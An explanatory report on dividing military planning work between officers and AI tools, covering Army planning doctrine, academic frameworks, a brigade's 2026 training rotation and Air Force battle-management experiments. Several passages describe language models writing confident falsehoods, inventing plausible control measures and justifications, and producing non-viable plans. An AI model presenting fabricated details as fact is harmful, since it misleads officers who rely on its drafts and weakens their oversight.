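# Human judgement in allocating tasks to AI within military planning

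## How military plans are made and where machines enter

Military planning turns an instruction from a higher headquarters into orders that smaller units can carry out. A commander does this with a staff, the officers who gather information, prepare options and write the orders. The US Army's method is the military decision-making process, seven steps that start when a headquarters receives a mission and end when it issues an order. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduces an Army handbook on the method by comparing the method to a weapon that needs a whole crew, and says it works only for staffs that have put in the training.

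Military staffs now have software that can do part of their planning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read a long order and list the tasks in it, or turn rough notes into a formatted document. Other programs combine sensor reports on a map or calculate routes and supplies. Such software is a decision support system if it informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Whether a commander can safely hand over a planning task depends on what the task involves.

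U.S. Army doctrine already divides the work between the commander and the staff. In *ADP 5-0* (2012), an earlier edition of the Army's manual on how headquarters run operations, the commander drives the process, and the staff helps the commander understand situations and make and implement decisions. Three officers who used AI tools in a brigade exercise and wrote about it for the Modern War Institute at West Point list the tasks of each. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, chooses the approach and accepts risk. The staff keeps its assessments current, synchronises the units, compares options and turns the commander's guidance into documents. The officers would limit AI to the staff's tasks.

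### The seven steps

In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, to seize a bridge intact within 72 hours so that an armoured brigade can follow it across. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so the brigade staff has 24 hours to plan.

The first step is receipt of mission. The staff collects maps and the division's order and updates its running estimates, which are each section's continuously updated assessments of its own area, such as intelligence or supply. The commander makes a quick assessment, divides up the time and gives initial guidance, and the staff sends the battalions a warning order so they can start preparing. A language model is useful here mostly for reading quickly. It can extract the tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's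 order and draft the warning order for an officer to check.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff works out what the order requires, including tasks it does not state. If the approach road is mined, for example, someone must clear it. The staff also separates facts from assumptions and studies the ground and the enemy. The commander uses this analysis to frame the problem, and might conclude that the main difficulty is reaching the bridge before the defenders can blow it up. The commander then issues the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on avoidable planning errors, cites official guidance that gives mission analysis 30 per cent of the time and the next step 20 per cent. For the brigade, that means about seven hours for mission analysis and five for the next step. The article criticises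 staffs for jumping straight to the next step.

Most early military use of language models has been in mission analysis. Teachers at the Marine Corps' staff college reported in War on the Rocks that students were more likely to use a model in this step than in later ones. An experiment published in Small Wars Journal found that models were strong on text-heavy tasks and useful where a staff lacked an expert, though people still had to supply realism, graphics and the final judgement. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) goes further, advising officers to ask a model to draft the initial problem statement before the staff first meets. That draft begins to frame the problem, a task doctrine reserves to the commander.

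In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans worked out in enough detail to compare. The brigade might land troops by helicopter at both ends of the bridge at night, or attack along the road behind heavy artillery fire. The commander guides this work by saying which ideas to develop and how much risk to accept. Software can generate many such plans quickly, and *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) reports that the US government asked small businesses in 2024 for ways to automate course-of-action work. In the brigade exercise, the plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer instead of asking AI to generate them.

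The staff then analyses each plan by wargaming it. One officer plays the enemy, and the group talks through action, reaction and counteraction, noting when the guns must be ready and where two units need the same road. The commander may choose which events to game. The staff uses the wargame to identify decision points, the moments when it expects the commander will have to make a choice, such as whether to commit the reserve if enemy tanks reach a certain crossroads. A language model can play the enemy, keep the record and look for clashes in the timetable. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that used models in this step to make the analysis faster and more rigorous.

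Numbers usually appear in the fifth step, course of action comparison, when the staff scores the plans against criteria the commander has approved. Suppose the criteria are speed, the chance of taking the bridge intact, and protection of the brigade's own soldiers, with 3 as the best score and 1 as the worst. The helicopter landing scores 3, 3 and 1, and the ground attack 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights, the landing wins by 7 to 6. If the commander counts protection double, the ground attack wins by 9 to 8. A program can add the scores and even estimate them, but the outcome here depended on the weight, which reflects how much the commander values protection. Staffs can make mistakes in weighting even without software. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), then its staff manual, contained errors in how to weight criteria, which the Army corrected in April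 2016.

At course of action approval, the staff briefs its recommendation, and the commander accepts it, changes it or sends it back for more work. The commander also formally accepts the risk at this step. A machine has little to do here beyond preparing the briefing. It has more to do in the last step, orders production. The staff turns the approved plan into a written order with annexes, maps and timetables, and the commander reviews and signs it. Much of the work is formatting and keeping the documents consistent, which suits a language model.

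The line between commander and staff is an imperfect guide to what a machine may do, because the commander chooses from what the staff brings. An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so a system that takes part in the earlier steps shapes the result even if a human makes the final choice. If a language model wrote the problem statement, and a program discarded a third plan before anyone looked at it, the commander has less freedom at the approval step than the briefing suggests. Pentagon policy has not solved this problem. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or presents commanders with ranked courses of action.

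### Prediction and judgement

A second way to divide the work is by the parts of a decision rather than by rank. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, borrow this approach from the economics of technology and argue that a decision has four parts. Data are the reports about the bridge and its defenders. Prediction is filling in missing information from available data, which includes both recognising a tank in a photograph and estimating where the enemy's reserve will be at dawn. Judgement is deciding what matters, how much, and which risks are acceptable (in economic terms, specifying the payoffs). Action carries out the choice and produces new data. In their account, recent advances in machine learning have made one of these parts, prediction, better, faster and cheaper.

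Bread and butter are complements, so when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, when prediction becomes easier, demand rises for its complements, good data and sound judgement. A staff that once had time to estimate the enemy's response to two plans can now do so for twenty, and somebody has to decide which outcomes would be tolerable for each. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that these complements may be missing in war, or scarcer than in business. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, explains that commercial systems learn from many repetitions in a setting with laws, while wars are rare and nobody enforces the rules.

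Sometimes, however, people can specify their judgement in advance, so that one decision governs many cases without further human attention. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, while for others, such as diabetes, the treatment depends heavily on the patient. A decision point in a military plan, such as "if the tanks reach the crossroads, commit the reserve", is an attempt to specify judgement in this way. When it works, authority can move up to the commander who wrote the rule, but when situations differ too much for a rule, authority spreads downwards because junior officers have to interpret each prediction on the spot.

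When a system becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, a difficulty that weather forecasters do not face. If the brigade's software is excellent at finding armoured vehicles near bridges, for example, the defenders can move infantry into the town's cellars instead, or feed the software false signals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to corrupt data at the tactical level and, at the strategic level, to attack judgement itself by using disinformation and moral controversy to divide an army, an alliance or a society. They therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

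Based on the theory, tasks can be sorted into four groups by data quality and the difficulty of the judgement. The table applies these two variables to the bridge.

| Data | Judgement | Who should do it, for Goldfarb and Lindsay | A task in planning the bridge attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful | Well defined | Machines have the advantage | Calculating fuel and road space for the march to the river |
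| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines together | Turning thousands of surveillance reports into an account of what the defenders intend |
| Sparse | Well defined | Automation is risky | Listing every suspected anti-aircraft gun near the landing zones as a target, from a few old reports |
| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Deciding how many casualties the bridge is worth |

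The target list is the case that can mislead a staff, because the instruction is so clear that they can easily forget how little information the answer is based on.

Goldfarb and Lindsay draw this argument from economic theory and military history, and do not test it by measuring staffs at work. Two doubts seem serious. First, an army may not invest in judgement even if it becomes more valuable. A headquarters could respond to readily available prediction by cutting the posts of the people who used to exercise judgement. Second, language models, which became common in staff work after the 2020 essay, mix prediction with judgement. A model that writes a complete course of action is predicting, in the sense of filling in missing text, but the plan it produces already contains choices about where to concentrate force and what to leave exposed. An officer has to separate those judgements from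 the predictions.

### Testing a particular system

A commander assessing an actual product needs more specific questions. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers such questions, grouped under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

Scope concerns the uses for which a system is fit. Deep learning systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they learned from. For example, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly on pictures of Russia or Germany. CSET also wants extra scrutiny for any system that predicts human behaviour. A missile's point of impact follows from physical laws, but an enemy's next move is harder to predict than even the weather, which can be forecast reliably only about a week ahead despite good physics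 and dense instruments. More data cannot remove all of that uncertainty, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one. Chatbots raise a further problem because they seem able to do everything. Vendors have shown a model acting as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, writes plans and sends commands to drones, and operators will probably use such a model for tasks that nobody has tested.

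Planners need to know whether the training data support the system's conclusions, and who or what is missing from them. A friendly unit with a bad radio disappears from the map. Data from one busy sensor can outweigh data from the others, and the enemy hides and deceives. Simulated data can fill gaps about things whose mechanics engineers understand, such as missiles and ships, but not about how a population would react to an occupation.

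In its discussion of human-machine interaction, CSET treats the operator and the software as one system. Language models produce confident falsehoods and invent justifications that match what the user expected. Research has found that such explanations lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. The more general danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a scout might see an empty field through binoculars but still report an enemy company there because the display shows one. CSET cites the Patriot and Aegis missile-defence systems as real examples of aids that people can defer to. Organisations have biases too. They extend easy-to-use tools to decisions the tools do not suit, and superiors come to expect the same work from fewer people.

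CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may run, train and qualify its operators, certify the unit repeatedly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record errors. As a precedent, it cites the Close-In Weapon System, a naval gun that can fire on its own, though the Navy enables that mode only under strict conditions. The brief relies largely on advertising and public statements because CSET did not know exactly how the products work inside. It is useful mainly for the questions it gives commanders to ask suppliers.

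The two frameworks agree about many tasks, and the exceptions are instructive. Consider writing up the approved plan as a formal order. The staff has all the information it needs and the format is fixed, so by Goldfarb and Lindsay's criteria a machine should do it. CSET's questions lead to a more cautious answer: the text will read smoothly even where it is wrong, and the officers checking it have been awake for twenty hours. The fuel calculation runs into similar trouble if the consumption records come from peacetime exercises. (Goldfarb and Lindsay do require that data be relevant, so a careful reader could move that task to another row of the table. But it is easy to file "logistics" under automation once and never look again.)

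The two approaches can also disagree the other way round. Goldfarb and Lindsay would leave people to estimate whether the town beyond the bridge will rise against the brigade, because the data are sparse and the judgement is difficult. CSET's approach could allow a narrow tool whose output does not overstate the evidence. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the framework, contrasts a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that reports that, in 90 per cent of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The second wording leaves the officer to decide whether this town resembles those cases. However, careful wording cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of cases, and the 2025 brief warns that past uprisings number in the hundreds at most.

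These differences arise because Goldfarb and Lindsay classify tasks, while CSET examines a particular system used by particular people. A commander could sensibly use the table to decide which tasks to consider for automation and CSET's questions to decide whether to trust a given product.

### Objectives, proxies and morale

A system can pass those tests and still have the wrong objective. Every program that makes recommendations has an objective, the quantity or instruction it uses to rank its outputs. A route planner set to minimise travel time will send the brigade down the main road, even if the commander's priority was to arrive unseen. Goldfarb and Lindsay call setting the objective the consummate act of judgement. CSET's questions cover it only indirectly, through the appropriate uses of a system.

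Often nobody can measure what the commander wants, so the staff uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, the number of vehicles a battalion reports as running is a proxy for its readiness to fight. It is a fair proxy until the battalion's officers learn that their superiors judge them by it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

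A plan can go wrong at this point if planners leave out morale because they cannot count it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, quotes a 1988 US Congress publication on a mathematical model of combat, which lists leadership, morale and tactical competence among the factors that cannot be quantified. The American colonel Trevor Dupuy did put morale, cohesion and fatigue into a formula for combat effectiveness, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in it. Leaving morale out is therefore understandable, but a model that compares only guns and soldiers treats a battalion ready to die for the bridge the same as one ready to go home.

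Planners who do take morale seriously can make the other mistake, which is to treat it as the target. To measure it they choose a proxy, such as the number of enemy soldiers who surrender, and they favour whichever plan should raise that number most. Suppose the proxy is accurate and the plan works, so that half the battalion at the bridge has surrendered after two days of shelling and leaflets. The division wanted the bridge intact, and a single lieutenant with a firing switch can still destroy it. Better figures on morale would improve the brigade's estimate of how long the battalion will hold out, but saving the bridge requires someone to reach the lieutenant before he fires or to cut his cable.

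## A brigade staff decides task by task what to hand over

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division, an infantry brigade, trained at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting Army units fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), three captains who served on the brigade's staff, describe in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* which planning tasks the brigade gave to AI tools and which it kept. Lajeunesse was also the brigade's innovation officer. In June, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answered reporters' questions about the exercise, and Wright (2026) provides the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

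The brigade had been preparing for about a year. Bell said each staff section, from personnel to supply, built its own bot by training a large language model on joint, Army and division doctrine and on the brigade's own formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports that the staff fed doctrine into the models, which may mean only that officers uploaded the manuals rather than trained the models on them. During the rotation the staff produced three complete brigade operations orders, in about 23 hours each. That pace meets the Army's one-third rule if the division allows roughly 70 hours between its order and the start of the operation. The captains say most brigades take much longer at a training centre, but give no figures for them.

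### The five tasks handed over

When the division's order arrived, officers first gave it and its supporting documents to an AI tool, which listed the stated and implied tasks, the limits on the brigade's freedom of action, the command relationships and the deadlines. The captains found this faster and less error-prone than scanning the order by eye, though officers still had to interpret and check the list. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Bell reported a time of under half an hour, perhaps for a different order.

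For mission analysis, the staff used a second tool to pull the relevant facts from the documents and arrange them in a structured draft. The operations officer could then bring that draft to the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still judged the assumptions and risks themselves and confirmed which tasks were essential.

The captains consider the third task, turning speech into an order, the most consequential. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence. He covered the terrain, routes, objectives, positions for covering fire and contingency plans, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. He spoke for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed every word. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format.

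Officers usually work out a plan aloud, correcting themselves as they go, but an Army order has five formal paragraphs. Normally somebody takes notes, interprets them and types them up, which takes hours, and the commander's intent can get lost. The captains say the AI tool preserved the officers' concept rather than inventing one. If this order also took 23 hours, the staff had about ten hours left to check and refine the draft.

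The fourth task was keeping the other documents consistent with the plan. In the bridge example from the previous section, moving the helicopter landing forward by half an hour would change the artillery timetable, the flight schedule, the battalions' tasks and the rehearsal script. The brigade used an AI tool to draft warning orders, timelines and synchronisation charts, which show what each unit should be doing at each moment, so that officers could spend more time improving the plan.

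Finally, the brigade's executive officer, its second in command, asked a tool for hard questions about the plan and took them to the staff's synchronisation meeting for the officers to answer themselves. One question was where the brigade would be most vulnerable during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions towards the enemy. Another was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

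### The tasks kept back

The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built the courses of action at the map, without AI. The captains say AI was left out because this step determines which action will decide the fight, where to concentrate force and what the reserve will do. These choices require tactical imagination, an understanding of the ground and the enemy, and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. The captains call keeping AI in the background at this step the most important finding of the rotation.

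Bell gave reporters a different reason, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". That claim could stop being true if models improve or engineers connect them to good terrain software. Part of the captains' reason would still hold, because someone would have to tell the model how many casualties a commander would accept for a bridge, even if it handled terrain perfectly.

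The brigade also kept AI out of five acts of command: determining the commander's intent, selecting the decisive operation (the action that directly accomplishes the mission), authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders. The captains' reason for all five is that command responsibility is the function for which the Army commissions an officer, so an officer can't pass it to a machine, whatever the regulations allow. Bell likewise said of the commander's intent, "That is my responsibility."

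On this view, the machine's accuracy doesn't matter. If an attack fails with heavy losses, the Army can question or dismiss the commander who accepted the risk, but it can't do either to a model. Lieutenant Colonel Huitt (2025), in *Leadership*, also wants people to keep the decisions, but mainly because AI systems produce falsehoods and enemies can tamper with them. He cites an experiment in which a commercial neural network misclassified 84 per cent of inputs that researchers had altered in ways people would not notice. Huitt's argument, unlike the captains', would lose force if systems became reliable and secure.

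The argument from responsibility, though, establishes only who must decide and sign, not who may write the first draft. Commanders already sign plenty of text that their staffs wrote. In a staff-training exercise described in Small Wars Journal, products written with a model averaged 20 pages and included updated commander's intent, whereas earlier summaries had rarely exceeded three pages. A training exercise carries less risk than a battle, but this one shows that not all Army staffs treat intent as off limits to a model.

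The captains' recommendation is looser than their brigade's practice. They would prohibit AI from writing the intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, this allows a model to draft the intent if an officer validates it. The captains want brigades to write these limits into their standing procedures before an operation, but a brigade would first have to decide whether to ban AI drafting of these products or allow it with human review.

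### The errors officers caught

Some of the AI drafts gave units the wrong designations, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement), or included control measures, such as boundaries or checkpoints, with plausible names that appeared nowhere in the original order. Travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, at least as much as the thirty-minute surprise in the executive officer's question about the artillery plan. Lajeunesse and colleagues warn that if a unit carried out an order containing any of these errors, soldiers could fire on their own side or miss a meeting with another unit.

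The captains call this problem "hidden confidence". The writing in a human draft is a rough guide to the care behind it. A tired officer who reverses two phase lines may also leave a sentence unfinished or misspell a village, which warns the reader. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether the facts in them are right or wrong, so the reader loses that warning. An invented checkpoint has a sensible name and sits in the correct paragraph. An officer has to check the division's order to catch it, and redo the calculation to catch a wrong travel time.

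The travel times also complicate Goldfarb and Lindsay's advice, which would leave fuel and road space to machines. That advice may well be right for a route-planning program, but a language model is a different kind of machine, and a staff that doesn't ask which software will do the job could use the wrong one to produce its march timetable.

The section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated, which the captains credit to training and discipline rather than luck. They may be right, but they don't say how many errors the drafts contained, and a list of the errors that officers caught can't show how many they missed. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the published orders line by line with the division's documents.

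Before a brigade uses AI, the captains want it to have a single authoritative version of the plan, version control and a named person to validate each type of document. They say a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. They have no such brigade to compare with, but the fourth task shows why they might worry. If a reversed phase line gets into the order and software then updates everything that depends on it, the same mistake will appear in the timeline, the synchronisation chart and the rehearsal script, and agreement between these documents is normally a reason to trust them.

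### Judgement inside the clerical work

The captains' rule leaves the conceptual work to people, but some of the staff labour they handed over includes conceptual work.

Extracting tasks from the division's order is one job that a brigade staff might partly hand over to a model. Suppose the division tells the brigade to seize a bridge, protect a hospital beside it and report on crossing sites upstream. A model can copy out all three tasks, but it needs information about the roads to add an unstated task, such as clearing a mined road. Essential tasks are those, stated or implied, that the brigade must complete for the mission to succeed. Calling the protection of the hospital essential means that the brigade will have failed if it takes the bridge but loses the hospital, and that is a judgement about what matters.

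The captains partly deal with this by having people validate the essential tasks. But the officer who validates them starts from the machine's list, and it is easier to spot a wrong item on a list than a missing one. The captains describe errors in the text but mention no omissions, either because there were none or because no one noticed them. An officer could guard against omissions by reading the division's order and writing a separate list before looking at the machine's, though this would use up some of the time saved.

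Turning speech into an order can also change its meaning. Suppose the plans officer says "take the bridge and make sure they don't wreck it". In Army orders, "seize" means to take possession of something by overwhelming force, and "secure" means to prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying it. If a tool picks one verb, that choice determines what the battalion puts first. The officer would probably notice the wrong verb if he checks the draft himself and is still alert in the thirteenth hour.

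Bell described a use of AI that is not among the captains' five. Drone sensors generated more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds, and the brigade processed all of them with AI. The intelligence section's bot helped the staff make sense of the enemy's activity. The officers at the map drew their courses of action by hand, but they relied at least partly on a picture of the enemy that software had helped to make. If the software had missed a few reports of a hidden reserve, the officers would have had little reason to plan against it.

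Authorising fires raises a similar problem. The brigade used target-recognition software on some of its drones, and the software's output fed into the system for calling in mortar fire or sending attack drones. Bell said the battalions sometimes fired a round less than a minute after identifying a target. Even if a person authorises every shot, a minute leaves little time to check the identification. Keeping the authority to fire with people leaves open how much time or information they should have when they use it.

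The executive officer's questions about where a plan is weakest are, by contrast, conceptual work, yet handing them to a machine seems fairly safe because a bad question wastes only a minute of a meeting. The staff could still wrongly assume that the machine had raised every question worth asking. So a commander might add a second test to the captains' rule by asking what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. By that test, the list of tasks from the division's order needs more protection than the captains suggest when they call it raw extraction.

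### A wider role for machines

In their article for the Modern War Institute, the captains argue that AI's most immediate value lies in relieving staffs of work without removing human judgement. They say that Major Michael Zequeira and Colonel Jason Adler have argued much the same in *Military Review*, an Army journal. The captains attribute only this general position to Zequeira, and it is compatible with many ways of dividing up the tasks.

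Adler divides tasks between people and machines quite differently from the brigade. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, published in August 2025, he proposes giving machines a part in developing, analysing and comparing courses of action. The article also appeared on an Argentine defence university's website as *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*.

| Planning task | 3rd Brigade at Fort Polk | Adler's proposal |
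| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission analysis | AI extracts facts and drafts; officers validate | AI also forecasts enemy movements and supply needs |
| Developing courses of action | Officers work by hand | AI generates many options and helps synchronise them |
| Analysing courses of action | Officers wargame, and AI helps to challenge the plan | AI runs thousands of simulated wargames |
| Comparing courses of action | No reported use of AI | AI estimates each option's probability of success |
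| Producing orders | AI drafts from speech and updates related documents | AI formats orders and drafts sections from templates |

Adler argues that staffs short of time often analyse only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and so may overlook others. They also rely on subjective judgements to compare their own options. He thinks software could examine many more possibilities and supplement the commander's experience with numbers. The captains don't answer this argument, because they show that their staff had more time to think but not that three officers at a map considered enough options.

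Part of the disagreement is about technology. Adler writes about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific, well-defined tasks, and looks five to ten years ahead. His examples include simulations and programs that learn from labelled records of past operations. Bell's complaint about language models and three-dimensional space doesn't apply to a simulation with built-in terrain.

The captains' objection about risk does apply. Adler describes an Army tool, the Automated Planning Framework, that generates courses of action and identifies the best one from its probability of success, the resources it would use and its effect on the mission. The result depends on how somebody weights these criteria, as it did with the scores for the two bridge plans. Adler wants human judgement to stay at the core of the process, so that judgement would have to enter before the program ranks the options.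 He acknowledges that such programs are in their infancy and that their benefits are "yet to be fully realized", so his proposal has even less field evidence behind it than the brigade's practice.

Adler and the captains both expect the enemy to attack communications. Adler would give brigades and battalions compressed models that run on local computers, and keep the fully connected tools for headquarters above division. The captains say their tools ran in a benign, connected and unclassified environment, and that cloud-hosted models might not be available in combat. They advise staffs to rehearse planning without the tools to avoid becoming dependent on them. Bell's command posts used a satellite link throughout the rotation, and by his account Geronimo never located them. The rotation therefore didn't show what this staff would do if it lost its tools halfway through an order.

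### What one rotation can establish

The rotation is good evidence that a prepared brigade staff can use these tools to write usable orders within a third of the available time. It is also good evidence of the kinds of error to expect, since the captains supported the project and had no obvious reason to invent faults in it. It is much weaker evidence that the tools caused the brigade's success.

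Bell said brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their defence order at about the time Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance, and that his was ready 72 hours ahead. (Breaking Defense took him to mean the battalions' orders.) The battalions had time to rehearse and to build more obstacles than they had planned, and the defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. He also said that faster mission analysis and orders work let the staff spend an average of just over four hours on wargaming.

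But the brigade had much else that was new. It had more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment. Its command posts were hard to detect and moved every 18 to 30 hours, so the staff could plan without interruption. Bell gave much of the credit for the attack to disciplined infantry, one battalion of which moved 17 kilometres around Geronimo unseen. The staff had also practised with its bots for a year, and a year of planning practice might speed up any staff. Nobody ran the same operation without AI, so there is no way to separate these causes.

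All of this evidence comes from the brigade's own officers. The press reports don't independently confirm it, because they cover the same session with Bell. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) discuss the Army's experiments with generative AI more broadly and call the true effect on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored".

The evidence is weakest on which tasks to hand over. The staff chose, in advance or along the way, to keep AI out of course-of-action development, though the captains describe this as a finding. Since the staff never asked AI for courses of action during the rotation, it had none to compare with its own. Its plans may have been better than anything a model could have produced, or it may have missed a good option that a model would have suggested. To find out, the Army could give the same division order to several staffs of similar experience, let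 some of them use AI to generate courses of action, and have experienced officers grade the plans without knowing which staffs had used it.

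## The Air Force tests machines against officers at writing plans

Unlike the brigade at Fort Polk, the US Air Force has compared plans made by people with plans made by machines. It ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a team of military programmers wrote planning tools at short notice. Battle managers, the officers and enlisted airmen who direct aircraft and assign targets during a fight, then worked through simulated combat with and without the tools. Advocates of smaller headquarters have used the results to argue for staff cuts.

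The plans were much smaller than the brigade's. Each course of action in these experiments addresses a single problem, such as how to strike one target, and the battle manager has minutes to produce it. Colonel John Ohlund directs the team behind the experiments, part of the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's project to link sensors, weapons and headquarters. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account of the third experiment, he gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each direction carries its own risks and needs its own tankers, surveillance aircraft and attacks on air defences. This problem involves a good deal of calculation, whereas the three officers at the brigade's map were deciding where to fight, so even a clear win for the machines in Las Vegas would not prove those officers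 wrong.

### Thirteen steps

Each experiment tested one step of the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. The model is closer to a very detailed job description than to an AI, though some press reports call it one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that it divides command and control into 52 choices and lists the information a person needs for each. Thirteen of the 52 belong to battle management, and the rest to command, planning and analysis. The Air Force also worked with the Navy on a separate model for planning, which has 12 steps, according to a speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024).

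Zall wants to use it to decide which tasks go to people and which to machines. In Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, he complains that people end the conversation by calling battle management an art. He argues that breaking the work into its elements allows "the identification of tasks best suited for our machine teammates" and of those that need a person. The brigade's captains divided tasks by asking whether the work was conceptual. The Air Force fixes the inputs and outputs of one decision, gives it to people and then to software, and measures how both perform. This is a real advance because a commander can check how many plans had enough fuel more easily than he can settle what counts as conceptual.

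But a single step can contain both prediction and judgement. The table uses an invented target, a mobile radar beside a fishing harbour, to illustrate the three steps the Air Force tested.

| Step | What it settles | For the radar | Judgement inside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceive actionable entity (DASH-1) | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Destroy it, jam it, or leave it alone and listen | Whether losing the radar would hurt the enemy enough to justify the danger to the harbour |
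| Match effectors (DASH-2) | Which weapon or other capability best suits the action | Rank a cruise missile, a jamming aircraft and a cyber attack | Whether "best" means quickest, surest or cheapest |
| Generate battle courses of action (DASH-3) | What else must happen for that weapon to work | Add a tanker, escorts and a sensor, and put them in order | How many crews to put at risk for one radar |

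Zall told DefenseScoop that he wants machines to do most of the computation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. But the first step the Air Force tried to automate also requires judgement, because its description includes the word "desirable". Officers can supply some of that judgement beforehand through rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Where no rule fits, a program that ranks the options must still use some criterion to decide which are more desirable.

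### DASH-1 and the doubling of work

In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked with programmers from four companies and from the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the Air Force squadron that hosts the series. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline, and then fought similar scenarios with the new software. The software proposed actions within limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. The problems ranged from attacking a target to rescue and resupply.

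The average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

People always went first and the tools second. By the second phase the battle managers had already fought one such scenario and spent days explaining their work to programmers, so some of the gain may come from practice. If Cannon's remark about errors referred to the error rate, three times as many valid solutions came with roughly three times as many invalid ones.

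### DASH-2 and the cloud problem

In July, six companies and the squadron's programmers had two weeks to write software that matched weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* draws on a reporter's visit to part of the event. The basic scenario was an air raid, in which aircraft enter enemy territory, hit their targets and leave. The battle managers could also call on Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber attacks. When a task arrived, the software ranked the available weapons, often with an explanation, and the battle manager chose. The companies tested their code in 45-minute simulations, while battle managers beside them pointed out what was wrong.

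One airman said that the job took his team about ten minutes without the tools. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many. The two officers were presumably measuring different things, but neither explained what. Claude's "courses of action" were probably closer to weapon pairings than to full plans, since Ohlund said that the next experiment would be about generating courses of action.

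Ohlund also said that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Having that many options could be useful. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he first thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. His example seems to support Adler's complaint that hurried staffs consider too few options, and a ranked list that included the satellite would help.

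Air Force accounts differ on how good the software's solutions were. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later, Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor, which finds its target by heat, without taking into account that the sky was cloudy.

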